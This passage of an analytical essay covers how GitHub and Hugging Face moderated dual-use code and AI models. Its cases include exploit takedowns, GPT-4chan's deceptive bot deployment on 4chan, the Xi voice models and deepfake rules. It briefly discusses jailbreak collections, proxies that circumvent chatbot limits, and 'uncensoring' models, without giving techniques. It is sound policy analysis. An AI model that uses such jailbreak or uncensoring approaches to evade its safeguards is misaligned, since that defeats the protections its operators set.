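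GitHub took the repository down. Developers protested that the program had many lawful uses in journalism, teaching and archiving, and human rights groups also objected. WITNESS's *Archivists' Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* warns that similar claims could restrict the archiving tools these groups rely on. It also quotes an email in which GitHub called Section 1201 "outdated and too broad" as applied to source code, but said it had to comply with the law.

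The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then wrote to GitHub on behalf of the program's maintainers. The dispute depended on the legal definition of a protection measure. A measure counts only if access to the work requires information, a process or a treatment that the copyright owner has authorised. YouTube delivers its videos with general-purpose web technology, and youtube-dl uses the same technology without breaking an encryption key. On this reading, youtube-dl had no protection measure to get around.

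GitHub accepted the legal argument, which addressed the main claim, and restored the repository in November. Tucker and colleagues add that the maintainer had also made a small edit to address the complaint about test examples that referred to copyrighted songs.

Because of the case, GitHub now gives every Section 1201 claim a legal and a technical review. It also promised $1 million for a developer defence fund. GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2021) explains that hobbyists who face such a claim often find it "simpler and safer to just fold". The fund pays for a fellowship at a Stanford Law School clinic that is independent of GitHub. When GitHub considers a claim valid and notifies the developer, it also offers free legal help from the clinic.

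Gorwa and Veale found more than forty such offers between June 2021 and September 2023, mostly to people whose programs downloaded media or modified video games. They could not tell how many of these people accepted. Developers have to give a name to formally dispute a takedown, which may deter those who are anonymous and fear a lawsuit.

GitHub had already led a campaign against automated copyright filters, which a 2018 draft of the European Union's copyright directive would have required platforms to use on uploads. Programmers who solve the same problem often write nearly identical lines, and open-source licences encourage reuse, so a filter would flag a lot of lawful code. The final directive excluded platforms for developing open-source software.

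### The Exchange removal

On 2 March 2021, Microsoft, which bought GitHub in 2018, announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four flaws to break into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Microsoft issued patches, but many organisations had not installed them. Hackers had entered at least 30,000 servers in the United States, according to Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub*.

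On 10 March a security researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub. It is normal for researchers to publish such code once a patch exists, to show that attackers could use the flaw. GitHub disabled Jang's code within hours. Its spokesperson acknowledged that proof-of-concept code has educational value, but cited the rule against "active" exploits and said attackers were already using the flaw.

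The removal looked worse because Microsoft owned GitHub and also sold the vulnerable product. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team, while GitHub's spokesperson presented it as GitHub's decision.

Jang was less upset than many of the critics. The researcher told Vice that the removal was "ok", that the code needed changes before it would work, and that the aim was to get people to patch their servers. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that proof-of-concept code can push organisations to install patches. Other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the staff or money to patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should publish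 defensive advice and keep the code private.

Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal hurt defenders, who could no longer study the code, while attacks continued. Tenable is a security company and benefits from open access to such material, but one researcher pointed out the next day that the code was still available elsewhere. Nobody in the debate offered figures on whether the removal prevented attacks or slowed defensive work. GitHub later allowed Jang and others to upload the code again.

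### The public comment period

GitHub asked for comments on a new rule at the end of April 2021. In *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, GitHub's chief security officer, Hanley (2021), distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code in support of security research". A GitHub contributor with the username vollmera (2021) posted the draft as a pull request, a proposed change that other users can discuss line by line.

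GitHub's old rule prohibited "any active malware or exploits". Read literally, it banned Metasploit, a toolkit that companies use to test their own defences. GitHub had nevertheless hosted Metasploit for years. The draft would have prohibited malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". GitHub thought this was narrower, but many security researchers thought it gave the company more power, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reported their discontent.

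Their best objection was that attackers use the same tools as everyone else. One commenter cited mimikatz, a program that had helped expose weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords but was also used by attackers every day. If any use in an attack counted as "support", a developer could lose a project because of something a stranger did with it. Another commenter asked whether a virus from the 1990s was still "active" if it infected a few old industrial machines. The draft also asked anyone publishing risky research to name a security contact, which some feared would expose anonymous researchers to legal threats.

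Hanley admitted that the attempt at clarity "has fallen short", as SC Media reported, and wrote that GitHub did not want to "adjudicate intent" in the abuse of dual-use projects. Staff revised the draft twice in May. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version on 4 June.

The consultation led to real changes in the rule. In the final version, GitHub explicitly welcomes dual-use research, defines harm and provides a right to appeal. It recommends naming a contact but does not require it. Tenable also asked GitHub to give up any power to restrict dual-use code, but GitHub refused.

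### How the dual-use rule works

| Situation | Response under the rule |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes malware or exploit code for research | GitHub allows it and assumes good intentions |
| Attackers abuse dual-use code very widely, with GitHub as their download source | GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by requiring a login |
| Somebody uses GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack that causes technical harm | GitHub prohibits it |

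Direct support includes delivering malicious programs from GitHub or using it to control infected computers. GitHub defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service, or data loss. The definition limits the prohibition to material that had no stated or implied dual-use purpose before the abuse occurred, so a testing tool does not become prohibited just because a criminal later downloads it.

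The login requirement targets automated downloads. Malware often fetches its next component from a public address, and a login page stops that request, while a researcher can still sign in. One participant in the discussion vollmera opened had suggested much the same measure. GitHub disables or removes the material only as a last resort, for example when somebody has posted it as a gist (a short file or snippet shared outside a normal repository), because GitHub can't put gists behind a login.

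GitHub makes restrictions temporary where feasible and does not use them to remove every copy. Staff try to contact the owner, who can appeal. GitHub also recommends that authors describe any dangerous material in the README.

Jang's code would probably have been safer under this rule. It was research, and criminals' exploitation of the same flaws would no longer have been enough reason to remove it. GitHub would have needed signs that attackers were using its own servers to distribute the code, and the reports from March include none. If GitHub had found such signs, it would have had to disable the code rather than require a login, because Jang had posted it as a gist.

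Hanley's wish to avoid judging intent was only partly fulfilled, because staff must still decide whether someone created a repository for an attack or attackers misused an honest project. But they can look at outward evidence, such as how the author described the code and what the code did before the attack.

The rule also depends on where code is published. GitHub runs npm, a registry from which programs automatically install packages of JavaScript code. Under the rule, npm is a place for using code rather than for research, so an exploit that is acceptable in a labelled repository may be unacceptable as an npm package that an unsuspecting developer could install.

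### What carried over to AI tools

GitHub took the same approach to deepfake tools in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), which promised to separate misuse from "legitimate dual or general use". Asking what a tool is for also works well for software that can write or draw many things. DeepNude had one evident purpose, whereas a chat program can play a cruel jailer or a gentle lighthouse keeper.

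Context is equally useful. A labelled collection of jailbreaks that helps developers test their models resembles proof-of-concept code, because it shows a weakness that somebody may be able to fix. Moderators have a much stronger reason to act against a program that automatically sends the same jailbreaks to produce threats against a real person.

The right to appeal also applies to AI projects. An appeal is of little use to an owner who doesn't know the reason for a decision, and Nixx had to write to GitHub twice and wait three days to learn which word was at issue. The same problem arose again in 2026, when GitHub banned a malware archive.

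The test for harm is much harder to transfer to jailbreak and role-play projects. A cyberattack leaves evidence such as crashed servers, lost data and requests from infected machines. Investigators may disagree about who is responsible, but they can usually tell when an attack is happening and when it has stopped, so code-hosting services can restrict code for a limited time. Code that exploits a flaw also becomes less dangerous once enough organisations have patched it.

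A story about torture causes none of the technical harms in GitHub's definition. Some readers may find it degrading or fear that it makes cruelty seem normal, while others may see an ordinary horror story. Moderators can't use server logs to determine who is right. If they put the jailer behind a login, they would have no attack to monitor and no obvious date to remove the restriction.

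## The first rules for AI-written text, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure game AI Dungeon, had to decide which fiction its players could create with a language model. In the game, a player types what a character does, and the model writes what happens next. Unlike users of a code host, the players did not upload software or download models. They typed into a game that relied on OpenAI's models, so Latitude could read the text and OpenAI could set conditions.

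Tom Simonite reported in Wired in May 2021 that OpenAI's monitoring had found players generating sexual scenes involving children, and that OpenAI had asked Latitude to act. Latitude introduced an automated filter in late April. Players soon complained that it also blocked harmless text, such as a mention of an "8-year-old laptop", apparently because it reacted to the age regardless of what the age described.

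The complaints about privacy were more serious. Latitude said that its staff might read stories the filter had flagged, including unpublished ones that many players had assumed nobody else would see. Around the same time, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that had exposed players' stories to outsiders.

In August Latitude said it would stop reviewing unpublished single-player stories and suspending players over them. It would instead use a filter to stop the model from writing the few kinds of material the company refused to generate. If the filter made a mistake, the player would lose one passage rather than an account. A host that offers weights for download can't filter the output this way because it doesn't control the running model.

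### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, released a video about a model called GPT-4chan. He had made it by training GPT-J further on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Gorwa and Veale put the training data at over 130 million posts, and *Automated Trolling*, an academic essay, puts it at over 134 million. Many people on that board write racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and the model learned to do the same. Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet".

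Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine bots wrote around 15,000 posts in 24 hours. By Kilcher's count, that was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts before he shut them off. Andrey Kurenkov, in The Gradient (2022), writes that users were confused at first but concluded from the number of posts that they were dealing with a bot.

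Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on its page. He also released code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. The model card warned that the output would very likely include hate speech and advised against using the model in the real world without strict limits.

### From a warning to a block

Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case and no specialised moderation department, so its staff debated the case with users on the model's public discussion page. KCramer wrote in *Decision to Post* that training a model on 4chan data and testing it was understandable, but letting it publish 30,000 unfiltered posts was not. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, objected mainly to the open download. She proposed the system medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their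 project and sign an agreement before they get access.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied three days after the model went online, calling the experiment with the bots "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after "a lot of internal debate", the company had decided to keep the model on two conditions. The model card and video had to warn clearly about its problems, and the online demo had to be disabled to make the model harder to use. Delangue thought researchers could learn from comparing GPT-4chan with other models, and he hoped it would help them study hateful text already in the training data of ordinary language models.

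Users pointed out that turning off the demo dealt with the smaller risk. A demo gives a visitor one reply at a time, while anyone with the weights can generate and post thousands automatically, as Kilcher had just shown. Hugging Face was already developing a gate, and several users wanted the weights offline until it was ready. Staff hurried to release the gate and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon blocked all downloads of the model.

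In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher (ykilcher) asked what would make the model acceptable and offered to accept warnings or registration. A staff member explained that the company had weighed three priorities: supporting open research, limiting the spread of racist, sexist and similar content that "directly hurts people", and working with the developer. Staff had first asked Kilcher for changes, but when time ran out, they decided that the potential harm outweighed the value to research. They later made the block indefinite because they could find no access gate or licence that would restrict the model to researchers.

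Hugging Face made the block on GPT-4chan permanent because it could not guarantee that people would use the model only for research. That reason applied equally to GPT-J, which Hugging Face kept online. A user in the discussion that KCramer started gave a better explanation, saying that GPT-4chan differed from most models in its exceptional tendency to produce toxic text. On that view, the block depended on how likely misuse was, and the lack of a reliable way to limit access to researchers only ruled out a milder response.

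Kilcher also objected to conditions under discussion that would have banned all experiments with humans or made the definition of misuse depend on the terms of other websites. The notice on the blocked page, which The Gradient reproduces, still defined misuse as intentionally generating harmful content "on all websites where bots are prohibited". His objection to that kind of definition was sound, because a campaign of automated abuse is no more acceptable on a website that allows bots.

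The block came too late to contain the model, which people had already downloaded more than 1,400 times. One user had put the weights on the Internet Archive and the other files on GitHub. AI Business's *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* also mentions the GitHub repository. Staff left the discussions on Hugging Face public but told Kilcher not to add a link to another download. He could keep a link to the project's website but had to delete the checksums (short codes for verifying a downloaded file) because they revealed that copies were circulating.

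Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before releasing the model. A staff member later wrote that the company should have asked him to wait until it better understood the trade-offs. Delangue had said the company would probably have discouraged the experiment with the bots if Kilcher had asked about it.

### The demand for proof of harm

Kilcher repeatedly asked critics for a concrete case of harm that came from having GPT-4chan online and that nobody could have caused with GPT-J, with an older model or with "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that he had heard of "absolutely zero instances of actual harm". He also said the model was hard to steer toward a particular target and so was a poor tool for hate campaigns.

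Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, replied in the same article that the harm was foreseeable, and that people need not wait for harm to occur before calling an idea stupid. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, was more concerned about scale. One person had produced 30,000 posts in a few days, and a coordinated group could produce many more.

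Kilcher wanted proof of actual misuse, while his critics judged GPT-4chan by its likely uses. Under Kilcher's standard, a host might never act, because it may not be able to tell which model wrote an abusive message. But Kilcher was right to ask what the model added. GPT-J and the 4chan posts were already public, so a skilled person could have built something similar.

The Gradient gives the most convincing answer. The project took about three months, and anyone who downloaded the finished model could skip the training. Kilcher had also explained the method in a popular video and published code for running the model. This shows that the upload made it easier for others to abuse people with GPT-4chan, though it doesn't prove that anyone else did. Neither side measured how much easier it became.

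Another objection came from a user who told Hugging Face's staff that "a model is a tool", like a knife that can hurt or protect people. The comparison is fair for GPT-J, which can write recipes as easily as insults, but weaker for GPT-4chan, whose extra training had pushed it toward the style of one hateful board. Kilcher denied that he had "explicitly designed" it to produce harmful content. The model did have a legitimate use, since researchers can use generated hate speech to train programs that detect it. But the researchers Kurenkov cites trained such generators without releasing them.

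Kilcher also cited a test result to argue for the model's value. GPT-4chan scored slightly better than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kurenkov noted that all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model could therefore improve its score by losing what it had learned and answering more randomly. On written answers, the test counts a true but irrelevant reply as truthful. Kilcher told Vice that the results had exposed weaknesses in the benchmark, which is much easier to defend than the claim that the model was more truthful.

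### Deploying the bots and hosting the model

Many criticisms of GPT-4chan combined Kilcher's deployment of bots on a forum with Hugging Face's distribution of the model. The two acts differed in who was responsible, who was at risk and what remedies were possible.

The bots made people on /pol/ part of an experiment without their knowledge or consent, and that objection holds whatever happened to the weights. Oakden-Rayner, quoted in Fortune (2022), objected that the forum had "many underage users" and members of the groups that the posts attacked. Kilcher called the project a prank and said that nobody on 4chan was "even a bit hurt", since such language was normal there. That may have reduced the likely harm, but users still had not consented, and Kilcher could not know how every reader had reacted. Bots with a harmless model would also have deceived people, though they would not have added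 to the abuse.

On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement titled "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". It had 360 signatures by 5 July, and the researchers who signed included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known in the field. They accepted that someone might have good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they condemned Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively. The statement did not ask Hugging Face, which had already blocked the model, to remove anything.

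The case against hosting is less certain because it depends on what other people might do with the model later. Hugging Face had not run the bots, and removing the model could not undo their posts. Kilcher similarly said that the hub was only a place to store the model and that the experiment was "not at issue" there. He was right that Hugging Face was not responsible for his bots, but the experiment was still relevant to its decision because it showed one way to misuse the model.

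### Hugging Face's rules from 2021 to 2023

Hugging Face's first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, prohibited misleading or unlawful content and allowed the company to remove anything "at our sole discretion" if it had a concern. GitHub had relied on a similar clause in 2015 when it removed a program over one word. Hugging Face's terms therefore allowed it to block GPT-4chan in June 2022, but it had no published standard for deciding whether to do so. Its *Terms of Service* (2022), which took effect that September, kept the sentence about sole discretion.

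The company published a content policy in August 2022, two months after the dispute. Gorwa and Veale found that the policy separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. It set fairly clear guidelines for comments, but for models the company only invited users to take part in a public discussion. There was still no specific rule for a model that wrote racist comments, as GPT-4chan did.

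The June 2023 policy applied one list of restrictions to both kinds of content.

| Date | Approach to models |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | General ban on unlawful or misleading content, with removal at the company's discretion |
| August 2022 | Separate category for models and datasets, with public discussion but no published principles |
| June 2023 | Same list of restrictions for models and comments, with attention to a model's origin, handling and use |

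Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) described consent as a core value, meaning consent both to what users see and to how people's identities are represented. GitHub's 2019 guideline on pornography did not include this idea.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, also from 2023, explains how the company wanted to handle complaints. A user who flags a model opens a public discussion on its page, where the owner can answer. If the community considers the model high-risk, staff can make it less visible in feeds and trending lists, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. Owners can also label violent or sexual projects "Not For All Audiences", which makes visitors click through a notice, much like GitHub's warning page.

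### What the 2023 clauses test

Gorwa and Veale observe that some of the 2023 restrictions concern intent and others concern results. Most of the clauses relevant to jailbreak and role-play projects fall into four groups.

| Test | Restricted content | What a moderator must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Sexual content created for harassment; code designed to damage or break into computers; proxies designed mainly to get around another service's restrictions | What the maker wanted it to do |
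| Promotion | Hate speech; content that promotes or glorifies violence, suffering or humiliation; encouragement of self-harm or weapons development | Whether the project encourages the thing it depicts |
| Use | Sexual content used for harassment or bullying | What people have done with it |
| Consequence | Content that harms others, violates someone's privacy or infringes their rights | Who suffered, and how |

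The proxy clause is the closest to a rule on jailbreaks. A proxy is a program that passes messages between a user and another service. One built mainly to get around the limits on a company's chatbot would break this clause even if all the resulting stories were gentle. The clause would not clearly cover a text file of jailbreak prompts, since that is not a proxy.

The promotion clauses are the most important for fiction and the hardest to apply. A writer can depict a cruel jailer without approving of cruelty, and many do so to condemn it. The rule on suffering and humiliation refers to the suffering "of another", but it is unclear from the list whether an invented prisoner counts. Gorwa and Veale add that "promotes" seems to cover both a model's purpose and its use in practice, so a moderator's answer could depend on which one they examined.

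"Content that harms others" is even broader. It leaves unclear whether the harm must already have happened, the same question Kilcher and his critics disputed. For GPT-4chan, staff could have avoided that question by treating the model as content promoting hate speech, but they would still have had to explain how a model promotes something when it writes only in response to a prompt.

Some clauses fit none of the four groups. The policy restricts "all sexual content involving minors", with no exception for fiction or text, so a moderator needs to look only at the subject. It also restricts content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. This is sensible for fake nudes, but it also covers political satire, which rarely has its target's consent.

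### The Xi Jinping models

In August 2023, Hugging Face received a request to remove a model that appears to have let users generate recordings of China's leader, Xi Jinping, singing. Its maker had used so-vits-svc, a free program for converting one singing voice into another. A related demo referred to Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi.

julien-c, in *Ethical issue(s)*, gave two reasons for disabling the singing model. The terms of so-vits-svc prohibited using the program for "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face's own rules prohibited impersonation without consent. The moderator invited anyone who considered the decision unjustified to reply. arcadiaaa123, in *Legal issue(s)*, reported the Winnie the Pooh demo under the same clause, and a moderator disabled it for the same reasons.

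The second reason had a clearer basis in Hugging Face's published rules, but the company did not apply it consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping But Not of Biden* found models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president, who had presumably not consented either. This may be because moderators responded to reports and nobody had reported the Biden models. But if a host acts only on reports, the people who complain most decide which politicians users can mock.

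### Enforcing other people's licences

Hugging Face's 2023 policy restricts content that violates "an applicable License", and the company lets uploaders choose from a large, open-ended range of licences. A software developer can therefore write a licence condition that Hugging Face later enforces against somebody else's model.

Licences that restrict how a model may be used were becoming more common. Hugging Face supported the OpenRAIL licences, which prohibit certain uses. Gorwa and Veale cite a count in which the share of Hugging Face's model repositories with such a licence rose from 0.54% in late September 2022 to 9.81% at the end of January 2023. Other developers wrote their own terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi, prohibits using it to harm "living beings in any way", and the licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, requires users to obey Chinese law.

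Such terms can help a host act against clear abuse, for example when someone uses a model to create undeclared fakes of real people. But a condition like Baichuan's could also extend one country's speech restrictions to others. If somebody in Brazil adapted the model to write satire about Chinese politicians, a complaint under the licence might lead the host to remove the adapted model worldwide, even though the satire was lawful in Brazil.

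The so-vits-svc clause was especially hard to apply. Moderators had to decide whether making a politician sing is a political activity, which may depend on the song. They also had to accept that terms for a training program applied to a model somebody made with it. The clause would prohibit a sympathetic campaign song as much as a cruel parody, so it was not a neutral safety standard. Hugging Face could have relied on its own impersonation rule and defended it publicly. Because it also cited the licence, it had to interpret a restriction it had not written.

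### GitHub's response to a similar request

GitHub had received a request about similar Xi voice tools in January 2021. Gorwa and Veale say it came from the Chinese authorities, and name the sender as the Beijing Network Industry Association. The request cited Chinese law, including a ban on content that harms "national honor and interest". GitHub published the letter. The researchers could still open many of the repositories from Europe, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. That does not show whether GitHub blocked them in China, or why some of the listed repositories were no longer available.

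The two hosts therefore seem to have treated similar projects differently. A request under Chinese law gave GitHub a reason to consider a China-only restriction. A licence has no territorial limit of that kind, and Hugging Face disabled its projects for everyone.

It is less clear who complained to Hugging Face. Its public collection of requests, *takedown-notices*, includes a file about Xi dated 22 August 2023 and another about a Xi text-to-speech model dated 29 August 2022. A later edit to both files is labelled "from author of so-vits-svc". According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face had redacted the 2023 request and revealed part of it only after journalists reported on their research. The company then said that the request came from the rightsholder.

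Some evidence supports that explanation. In *Legal issue(s)*, a user called arcadiaaaaa claimed to have co-written so-vits-svc when reporting another project under the same clause, and repeated the claim in a further report. But an account name does not prove who is using the account, and even a real author might have complained under pressure from officials. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied any. They found no formal request behind the removal of the Winnie the Pooh demo, and the only known complaint about it is the public report by arcadiaaa123.

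The Chinese government had also blocked Hugging Face in China. The company confirmed the block, which it called "regrettable", a few weeks before 404 Media published its article. Critics accused Hugging Face of serving Chinese propaganda. A wish to regain access to China could have influenced the company, but none of the published notices or comments shows that it did.

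## GitHub's 2024 rule on deepfake tools and the question about storytelling

By 2023 GitHub's rules prohibited non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they did not mention programs for making it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American advocacy organisation, wanted the company to ban those programs too. In spring 2023 and again a year later, NCOSE put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List", an annual list of organisations it accuses of contributing to sexual exploitation.

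NCOSE opposes pornography, including pornography that consenting adults make. It was called Morality in Media until 2015, and under that name it described itself as the leading national organisation "opposing pornography and indecency". NCOSE argued that the new name better exposed the links between pornography, sex trafficking and child abuse.

NCOSE's *GitHub on 2024 Dirty Dozen List* (2024) is a letter of 3 April to the heads of GitHub and Microsoft, with the previous year's letter attached. In the 2023 letter, NCOSE accused GitHub of hosting DeepNude, DeepFaceLab (a face-swapping program) and Unstable Diffusion (a community that generates pornography with the image model Stable Diffusion). It also objected to scrapers, programs that download large numbers of pictures from pornography sites, because people had used them to collect training data that included recordings of real abuse.

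Some of the complaints were about GitHub's procedures. NCOSE wrote that GitHub scanned for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) but allowed software that had generated it. NCOSE had also reported several repositories in November 2023 and sent reminders in December, but received only automated replies.

The letter made five demands:

- Ban repositories for sexual deepfakes, "nudifying" and AI-generated pornography.
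- Ban repositories for scraping pornography.
- Look for violations without waiting for reports.
- Make school pupils' repositories private by default.
- Add parental controls, teacher controls and age limits.

The first demand applies regardless of consent, so it would cover a program that draws only fictional adults as well as one that makes fake nude images of a colleague.

### How well the allegations hold up

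NCOSE was right that copies of DeepNude remained on GitHub, as Gorwa and Veale also found.

The letter's figures are less reliable. It reports a 20% increase in "nudification" repositories, from 54 in May 2023 to 68 in February 2024, but that is an increase of about 26%. A larger problem is that NCOSE counted search results for "deepnude", which could include programs for detecting fake nudes. The 2023 letter claimed only that "some" of the 54 results contained the original code.

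NCOSE also wrote that people used DeepFaceLab to make about 95% of all deepfake videos. Its source was a paper by the program's own developers. mrv8x's 2021 fork of the project, *DeepFaceLab*, preserves a README with the same claim. Developers have an obvious reason to exaggerate their program's popularity, and neither letter cites an independent count. In one place, the 2023 letter changes the claim to 95% of all *sexual* deepfakes, which the README does not support.

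NCOSE's public campaign page, *An Ecosystem of Exploitation*, goes further than the letters. It describes GitHub's three most popular repositories with the tag "deepfakes" as "dedicated to" making synthetic sexual material, though one of them, faceswap, also had harmless uses. In a section on AI-generated CSAM, the page calls GitHub "the source responsible for all the concerns" but does not trace most of the cases it lists to software from GitHub.

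### The April 2024 proposal

GitHub published a draft rule later that April and invited comments until 20 May. In its announcement, it gave two reasons for the rule and did not mention NCOSE. One was the number of elections due that year, which had raised concern about fake videos, images and automated phone calls. The other was a series of prominent NCII cases that had led state and federal legislators to propose new laws.

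The draft prohibited projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" either of two uses of synthetic or manipulated media. One was making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and the other was making anything that counts as misinformation or disinformation under GitHub's policy.

"Designed for" refers to a program's purpose, so it fits DeepNude well. The other verbs cover a project's messages to its users, so a general face-swapping program could break the rule through a single sentence or link in its README, even if its code has many harmless uses.

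GitHub modelled the draft on its 2021 dual-use rule, but that rule expressly allows research and the 2024 draft did not. GitHub's promise to protect legitimate uses appeared only in the announcement.

### Objections and replies

The discussion is public in GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*. Staff answered some of the main objections but not others.

| Objection | Staff reply |
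|---|---|
| The rule might ban Stable Diffusion and popular programs for running it | It would not affect general-purpose tools |
| If Stable Diffusion stays, the rule will not prevent deepfakes | It would make tools "configured for harm" much less available to a mass audience |
| The rule is vague, and a maker could market a harmful tool as something else | Staff consider the project's context, its described use and other factors |
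| GitHub should target the finished images, not the tools | No direct reply |
| GitHub tolerates programs for cheating in games, which also exist only to do harm | "Your feedback has been received", with no further changes planned |
| Who decides what counts as misinformation or a deepfake tool? | No direct reply, though staff later mentioned appeals |

The reply about Stable Diffusion removed the most serious fear, but the user who raised the point had also mentioned LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an image model to reproduce a particular style, object or person. Unlike Stable Diffusion, which is a general model, a LoRA can target one real person. Staff did not explain how they would treat such an add-on if it came without any sexual description.

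Staff offered no evidence that the rule would reduce the number of fakes. Their argument is still plausible for casual users, because making a fake nude with a general program requires finding the right components and learning to use them, whereas DeepNude needed only a photograph. The rule would affect determined users much less.

The complaint about disguised tools was sound, and the reply only partly addressed it. "Other factors" could include the sample pictures, the default settings or the sites a project links to, but staff did not name any. They also did not answer the question of how often people must misuse a tool before it breaks the rule.

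One user compared deepfake software to a kitchen knife, as a Hugging Face user had done with GPT-4chan. The comparison again suits only general-purpose tools. In practice, GitHub's staff first decide which programs are general-purpose, and GitHub also hears the appeal.

The user who asked about cheating software had reported such programs to GitHub years earlier, and the company had said it would not act. A commenter called the brief acknowledgement "a non-answer" and asked, "Why all the attention on AI only?" The thread shows no reply. GitHub could reasonably have answered that NCII harms an identifiable person in a way that cheating in a game usually does not, but that would not have explained why a rule against disinformation tools was more urgent than one against cheats.

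### Uncensored models and "unethical" stories

The exchange most relevant to role-play projects began when a user called Leokratis asked whether the rule would affect uncensored models or techniques for uncensoring them. Leokratis gave several reasons for hosting such models, including the study of bias, and added that some forms of alignment (the training that shapes a model's behaviour) would allow "unethical" acts "in the context of storytelling". Leokratis said a rule limited to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of humans would be "perfectly fine", and was mainly worried about research projects.

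A staff member replied that the rule would generally not prohibit uncensored models, or code and documentation for uncensoring them, "for research purposes such as the ones you highlighted", but would prohibit such a project if it was specifically for generating NCII or disinformation. The staff member acknowledged that research projects can fall into grey areas and said users could appeal. They added that GitHub does not allow projects "directed toward malicious ends" and welcomes research "shared in good faith".

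The reply never mentions stories, and writing one is not normally research, though a novelist could read the reply as permission because Leokratis had highlighted storytelling among the uses. Suppose the lighthouse game's author wants an uncensored model because the original refuses to let the keeper threaten a smuggler. The staff member's summary doesn't cover that project, because the author is not studying anything and has no malicious aim.

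The rule's wording gives a clearer answer because it covers only NCII and misinformation or disinformation. The keeper's threat is neither, since it involves no intimate image and the player knows that the smuggler is invented. Most violent or disturbing fiction therefore falls outside this rule, whether or not anyone calls it research. The author would still have to check GitHub's other rules, because the staff member was answering only about this one.

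Stories that involve real people or imitate factual writing are harder to judge. A game might generate news bulletins about an invented war, which its players would recognise as fiction. If somebody posted one elsewhere without the context, readers could take it for a real report. The rule's verbs are broad, so it is unclear whether GitHub would decide that the game breaks the rule, though a clear label in the README would help the author's case.

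A sexual story about a real neighbour raises the issue of consent, but the rule refers to "imagery", and GitHub's announcement discussed realistic images, audio and video. Staff did not explain whether written material could count, so in May 2024 an author had to infer the answer from a rule about deepfakes. GitHub later wrote a rule that names language models.

The assurance to Leokratis also had limited authority. A staff member gave it in a comment and qualified it with "in general", and GitHub did not add it to the rule. A moderator who read only the published text would find no exception for research or fiction.

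### The rule takes effect

The rule took effect on 21 May 2024 with its wording unchanged, whereas GitHub had revised its 2021 draft on malware twice after criticism. Tucker and colleagues report that after the 2024 rule took effect, GitHub took down some projects "specifically oriented toward NCII and disinformation" and let other users edit theirs. They don't name the projects or give numbers, so their account doesn't show how staff handled borderline cases.

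NCOSE claimed credit for the rule in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, arguing that the timing was probably no coincidence because GitHub "began considering" the change a week after the group published its 2024 list. But GitHub published a finished draft that month, and may have started work on it earlier. The campaign could still have influenced the company, since NCOSE had been making similar demands for a year. NCOSE had also sent a copy of its April letter to Tucker, who later co-wrote a case study of the rule that does not mention the campaign. According to NCOSE, GitHub never acknowledged its emails.

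GitHub had announced the change on its blog and taken public comments for 30 days, but NCOSE described it as "quietly made". The group learned about the rule only in September, from a government announcement, so it seems to have missed the consultation on one of its main demands.

In that announcement, the White House (2024) listed the rule among steps companies had taken since its call for action in May. The White House's *A Call to Action to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2024) dates from 23 May, two days after the rule took effect, so it cannot have prompted the change. In its September list, the White House mentioned only the part of the rule that covers NCII and left out disinformation, which GitHub had given as its first reason for proposing it.

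### DeepFaceLab

The best-documented dispute under the new rule concerned DeepFaceLab, which replaces one person's face in a video with another's. Its developer, who uses the name iperov, had kept it on GitHub since 2018. By July 2024 more than 46,000 users had marked it as a favourite and it had over 10,000 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

iperov's *DeepFaceLab* was closer to a general tool than DeepNude was. Its README lists YouTube channels that use the program, including one known for convincing fake videos of the actor Tom Cruise. It also warns that there is no "make everything ok" button and that users have to spend time learning the process.

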